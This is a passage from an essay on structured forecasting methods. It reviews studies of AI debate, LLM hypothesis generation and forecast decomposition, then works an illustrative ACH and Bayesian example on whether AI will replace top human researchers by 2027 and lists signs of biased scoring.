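People can also ask a model for advice and then judge for themselves. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing arguments from GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

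| Judges' prior beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both became about seven percentage points more accurate after a debate. The single adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. Among the sceptics, the final difference of 4.7 points between debate and a single adviser could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.2).

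The single adviser did harm because people tended to believe it. Going by the study's counts, mainstream judges were right in 86% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, but in only 29% when it argued for a falsehood. For sceptical judges the figures were 82% and 47%. An adviser that was always right would therefore have been more useful than a debate. If mainstream judges had kept responding the same way, an adviser that was right about 74% of the time would have matched the debate. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, which is usually the case with claims about AI risk.

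The judges were overconfident even after a debate. Their Brier score was 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. With a single adviser it was 0.335. The claims also had answers in the scientific literature, and both debaters could cite relevant sources. The debater arguing for the truth would probably have less of an advantage in a dispute about the year 2100, where neither side has decisive evidence.

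A similar debate could be part of an adversarial collaboration like the one between AI sceptics and concerned researchers. Models could prepare the strongest case for each side, and the human opponents could correct it. But a model imitating an opponent may be a poor substitute for the person. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's background and COVID-19 beliefs and had it judge the same claims after a debate. It was right 77% of the time when the debaters knew nothing about the person it was imitating and 79% when they could adapt their arguments to that person, while the participants themselves were right 70% of the time. But it agreed with the imitated person's verdict in only 66% of cases, so its reactions would be an unreliable guide to which arguments could persuade a real sceptic.

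### Structured methods as instructions for models

A user can also tell a model to follow a structured technique such as ACH. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the first step of ACH, generating hypotheses. They took 988 cases from scientific papers, accident investigations and other expert documents, removed the conclusions and asked 15 models what might explain or follow from the evidence. Another model then compared the proposals two at a time. Proposals drawn from the experts' own documents ranked fourth, behind those from three of the 15 models.

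Giving the models "structured analytic skills" had mixed effects, depending on the model. These results are no more encouraging than those of ACH with people. The comparisons also measured how good the hypotheses looked to a judge, not whether they were true. The study casts doubt on rubrics as a way to rank such work. When the judge scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, the models' average scores differed by less than a point, whereas direct comparisons separated the models clearly.

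Testing ACH directly as a prompt would be inexpensive. Researchers could give models the problem about the captive and the four tribes, with and without the eight steps, and see whether the steps lead the models to ignore the population shares as the human analysts did. The researchers could then vary the numbers and repeat the test thousands of times.

Splitting a forecast into parts has clearer support. *Analytica* (Cheng, Richardson and Chin, 2026) describes a system that breaks a proposition, such as "buying this share is the best strategy for the next year", into a tree of simpler ones. AI agents research the simplest propositions and score each from 0 to 1, and the system combines the scores up the tree into one for the original proposition. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 736 events in financial and prediction markets, using three kinds of research agent and three ways of combining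 the scores. The table shows how often the system gave the highest score to the option that turned out best. Random choices were right 48% of the time.

| Research agent | No splitting | Model's overall judgement | Logical formula | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic web search | 53.9% | 63.2% | 57.6% | 65.6% |
| Data analysis | 62.0% | 68.9% | 62.8% | 70.1% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 63.0% | 69.2% | 66.3% | 71.1% |

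Splitting the question and using a weighted sum raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. The 15.84% improvement that Cheng and colleagues report is relative to the original accuracy. Some of the gain came from more research, since the version with basic web search cost 13 times as much as a single search. But another method of extended reasoning cost about the same and reached only 60.2% accuracy, so the extra spending can't explain the whole gain.

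The weighted sum was only slightly more accurate than letting the model read the reports on the parts and choose an overall probability. With the two stronger research agents, the model's chosen probabilities had Brier scores as good as or better than the weighted sum's.

The logical formulas did worse partly because they multiply scores when a conclusion needs several propositions to be true, which makes the result sensitive to mistakes. If three propositions each score 90%, lowering one to 80% reduces their average by 3.3 percentage points and their product by 8.1. A weighted sum may suit a share price, which many separate factors push up or down, but it would be a serious mistake for an argument whose premises must all be true. For example, Carlsmith's six ratings average 64%, while their product is about 5%.

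A prior can also affect the result in Analytica, because the model chooses the weights when it already has the scores of the parts. It could favour a conclusion by adjusting the weights, as Ruth could in ACH0. If the model set the weights before the research began, it couldn't adjust them to fit the scores. Comparing the two versions would show how much this changes the result.

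## One disputed AI claim scored step by step

Ruth and Tomas will score the claim that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive by the end of 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which language models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, so Ruth and Tomas will do the scoring themselves. The evidence is real, but all of Ruth and Tomas's ratings and probabilities are illustrative.

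### Two positions from November 2026

The case for the claim comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.

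This was a large change. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected such an AI soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had therefore sped up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

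Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it changes society will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a way to make them faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had called AI a "normal" technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), but they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

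Both positions could be right. In December 2027 a company could have an AI that outperforms every human researcher while hospitals, schools and most offices work much as they do now. If Ruth and Tomas scored the claim "AI will transform the world by the end of 2027", evidence that businesses adopt AI slowly would count against a forecast about research.

The two texts do differ on one relevant point. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, and much research is open-ended. However, they give no probability for the 2027 claim, so Tomas's doubts in this example are his own.

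Ruth and Tomas settle on this wording: "By 31 December 2027, at least one AI company will have AI that does research better without any humans than a team of the world's best human researchers would without any AI." The forecast lapses if companies or governments deliberately slow development by a lot before then. Lifland and colleagues are calling for such a slowdown, and if it happened, nobody would learn whether their date was right. Whether a company lays off its researchers would not settle the question, since it might keep them if people and AI did better together. Ruth and Tomas agree to accept the verdict of an outside evaluator who has worked inside the company.

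### Checking the evidence

They choose five pieces of evidence and ask how likely we would be to see each one in late 2026 if the claim were true and if it were false.

The METR report on Anthropic comes first. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*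 (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the whole case.

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If this pace held until the end of 2027, the longest horizon would be about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks.

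METR's trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR estimates each task's length by averaging the times of the people who completed it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

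It is harder to say what a long horizon would mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear which time horizon, if any, would show that AI could replace a company's programmers, and replacing its best researchers would be harder.

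The third piece of evidence is AI's poor performance on open-ended research. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI ability.

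This evidence counts against the claim, but less than it may seem to, because the claim is about December 2027 and today's models could easily fail such tests even if models pass them by then. Both sides could quote METR's (2026) assessment in a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, where METR called the model a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

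Ruth and Tomas also consider how AI companies use their own models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons he had estimated from benchmark scores, using an 80% success rate. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, he estimated a time horizon of nearly 27 hours from benchmarks and about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. Naam discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some tasks in the internal data may be impossible. Either would make the gap less relevant to the claim, which requires only one company to succeed.

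Finally, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. This is good evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' view that other bottlenecks limit AI's effects. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will outdo the best researchers at one company, so Ruth and Tomas think the finding would be about equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

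### The matrix

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) needs rival hypotheses, so the future is divided into three periods that don't overlap and together cover all of it. The evidence is rated on the usual scale from −2 to +2.

| Evidence (illustrative ratings) | By end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | After 2030 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress twice as fast | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Time horizons double every 3.6 months | +1 | 0 | −1 |
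| Poor results in open-ended research | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Short tasks in OpenAI's and Google's own work | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Coding up by up to 180%, releases by 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Points against | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The period from 2028 to 2030 ranks first under ACH because it has no points against it, though it has none in its favour either. Because it is the middle period, neither fast progress on benchmarks nor failure at open-ended work is surprising. A scorer who wanted a particular period to win could add an earlier and a later one for the evidence to count against.

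### The likelihood ratios

To apply Bayes' rule, Ruth and Tomas replace the ratings with the probability of seeing each piece of evidence under each hypothesis. They combine the rows on open-ended research and work inside the companies, because both reflect the same weakness in messy work. The last column divides the probability for 2027 by the average for the two later periods, which treats those periods as equally probable.

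| Evidence (illustrative probabilities) | By end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | After 2030 or never | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress twice as fast | 60% | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Time horizons double every 3.6 months | 60% | 50% | 30% | 1.5 |
| AI much weaker at messy work | 35% | 40% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Coding up by up to 180%, releases by 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 2.1, so the evidence roughly doubles the odds that the claim is true. (The exact figure is nearer 2.2 because the evidence also shifts the balance between the two later periods, but the percentages below are the same.) The evidence favours 2027 over 2028 to 2030 alone by about 1.6 to 1. ACH ranked 2028 to 2030 first, but it did not count how much better 2027 predicted the fast progress than its rivals did.

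The final answer still depends on the prior. Suppose that before reading any of these reports, Ruth gave the claim 50% and Tomas gave it 10%, and each divided the rest equally between the later periods. Ruth should now consider 2027 the most probable period, at 68%. Tomas should raise 2027 to 19% but still consider 2028 to 2030 the most probable, at about 56%. Only Tomas ends up agreeing with the matrix, which would have given both of them the same ranking whatever they believed at the start.

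The ratios also depend on what Tomas expects if the claim is false. If he were 90% sure that the date would then be after 2030, the ratio for Anthropic's faster progress would rise from 2 to 2.7. If he were 90% sure that the date would be between 2028 and 2030, the ratio would fall to 1.6. The report on Anthropic should therefore have more effect on someone who expected to wait decades than on someone who expected to wait until 2029.

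### How a small tilt hides in the total

Ruth and Tomas have so far agreed on every ratio. Now suppose they rate the evidence separately, and each shifts the ratio in every row by a factor of 1.3 towards their own side, except in the row on coding and releases, which they agree makes no difference.

| | Agreed | Ruth | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress | 2 | 2.60 | 1.54 |
| Time horizons | 1.5 | 1.95 | 1.15 |
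| Messy work | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Combined ratio | 2.1 | 4.6 | 0.96 |
| Ruth's probability, from 50% | 68% | 82% | |
| Tomas's probability, from 10% | 19% | | 9.6% |

None of these ratings looks unreasonable, and Tomas even accepts that two of the three rows favour the claim. But his total implies that the evidence cancels out and that he was right all along. An honest reading would have nearly doubled his probability. Ruth's total makes the evidence look more than twice as strong as it is.

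Ruth's odds started nine times as high as Tomas's, and fair ratings would not have changed that. After the tilt, her odds are 43 times as high as his. A reader who sees only Ruth's 82% can't detect the tilt, because someone who began at 69% and used the agreed ratios would have reached the same figure.

### Safeguards, in order

Ruth and Tomas start again, and before rating anything they settle the three periods, the list of evidence and a limit on how much any one row can count, say a ratio between 1/3 and 3. Uhlmann and Cohen's police chief experiment directly supports this step. But Ruth and Tomas can guess which side each row will help, so each proposes half the rows and can object to the other's.

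They then rate each row without seeing the other's ratings or a running total. The evidence for this is less direct, since neither Kahneman's army interviews nor Schweitzer's work at the CIA isolated the effect of hiding the total. At this stage they can also ask how they would have rated the opposite result, an exercise that reduced bias in two experiments. If METR had found no acceleration at Anthropic, the agreed probabilities would give that finding a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and Ruth would have to lower her estimate from 50% to 36%. If she would have dismissed such a finding, her 2.6 is too high.

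Next they find more scorers to work independently. This safeguard has the best support, since averaging as few as three people's judgements made the intelligence rubric's marks more consistent and the UK analysts' probabilities more accurate. But the scorers need different starting beliefs. Ruth's 4.6 and Tomas's 0.96 have a geometric mean of 2.1, the agreed figure, because their tilts are equal and opposite. Averaging three colleagues who shared Ruth's prior and tilt would still give 82%.

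The next step is to group overlapping evidence, and this claim has a lot of it. Lifland and colleagues list six methods of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Giving each method a separate row at 1.5 would multiply the odds by 11, but the methods aren't independent. One selects the runs of the group's existing model that match METR's estimate, another extends the recent pace of progress, two use staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and a fifth extends a graph from Anthropic. Together they should get one or two rows at most, and the METR report already has one.

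Several other findings belong in the same group. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July, but METR wrote it during the same visit and with access to the same kind of internal data. The time horizons may overlap with the acceleration, since both were measured mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured in several indicators may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. If the overlap were complete, the ratio of 1.5 would become 1 and the total would fall from 2.1 to 1.4, leaving Ruth at 58% and Tomas at 13%.

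Arithmetic is the main support for grouping. Experiments have not shown that people group overlapping evidence well when someone tells them to.

Ruth and Tomas then vary the weights. If every ratio were 1.3 times too high or too low, the evidence could multiply the odds by anything from 0.96 to 4.6, which would put Ruth between 49% and 82% and Tomas between 9.6% and 34%. They also leave out one row at a time. Without the report on Anthropic, the evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.05, so almost the whole case for raising the probability depends on a single report, and Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence in it. Finding this dependence is probably the most useful result of the exercise for them.

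The quality of a source also affects its weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of how its staff used AI, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. An experiment is better evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either a newer or an older Anthropic model for eight hours. People using the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older one achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot with only one task, making a program run faster, and success at that is easy to measure. Ruth might give the survey a ratio of 1.1 and the experiment 1.3.

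Varying the weights shows whether the verdict depends on them, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate. ACH users in the UK trial tested their assumptions far more often than the other analysts, but their probabilities were no better.

Ruth and Tomas publish the prior and the evidence separately. The evidence multiplies the odds by 2.1, which takes Ruth from 50 to 68% and Tomas from 10 to 19%. Separating the two follows from Bayes' rule, and Zlotnick recommended something similar to the CIA. The capital punishment experiments also give some support for recording both figures, since people's marks seemed more biased than their changes of belief. It would help to have both figures from the AI Futures Project too. If one of its members had gone from 30 to 60% for the end of 2027, for instance, the new evidence would have multiplied that person's odds by 3.5, and others could ask which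 reports justified more than the 2.1 found here.

A forecaster's record should inform the prior. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted for 2025, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Tomas can cite this as a reason for his low starting figure, and Ruth can reply that few people came as close. Neither should also use it to discount the rubric's rows, because that would count it twice.

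Last, they each name something that would lower their probability and a date by which they expect to know. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with improved models. Ruth might say she will drop from 68% to 45% if expert reviewers still reject all the papers in June 2027. If she gives that result a 40% chance, then to be consistent she must rise to 83% if it doesn't happen. Tomas, who is already doubtful, should also say what would raise his figure, such as METR's staff choosing to use several AI-designed tests.

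Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were poor judges of what would change their minds, which is a reason not to rely too much on such promises. Still, a dated prediction lets other people check whether the scorer kept to it.

### Signs of a laundered score

Some signs are visible in a single scorer's sheet:

- The final probability is close to the prior even though the scorer rated several strong pieces of evidence, as with Tomas's 10 and 9.6%.
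- Every row favours the same side. If a claim is still in serious dispute, a fair list will usually include something awkward for both sides.
- The scorer examined the methods of unwelcome studies closely and took the welcome ones on trust.
- Reports that repeat one another have separate rows when they support the scorer's view and share a row when they don't.
- The scorer added rows, changed the weights or redefined a hypothesis after seeing the total.
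- The scorer publishes a precise final figure without a prior, or can't name any result that would lower it.

Other signs appear only when people compare their sheets. Each of Ruth's tilted ratings is 1.69 times Tomas's, on evidence as different as benchmark trends and rejected papers. If they disagreed about one fact, such as whether Anthropic's benchmarks are a fair measure, their ratings would differ mainly on that row. A consistent gap across rows suggests a difference in general attitude. With more scorers, one could test this by checking whether those with higher priors also give higher ratios on nearly every row.

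The same pattern can have an innocent cause. Ruth may work with these models every day and know that the reports understate what they can do, which would justify a higher ratio in every row. To find out, someone can ask her for the reason behind each rating and see whether Tomas, who doesn't share her conclusion, would change his own rating after hearing it. If her only reason is that the claim seems likely to be true, her 50% already includes that belief.
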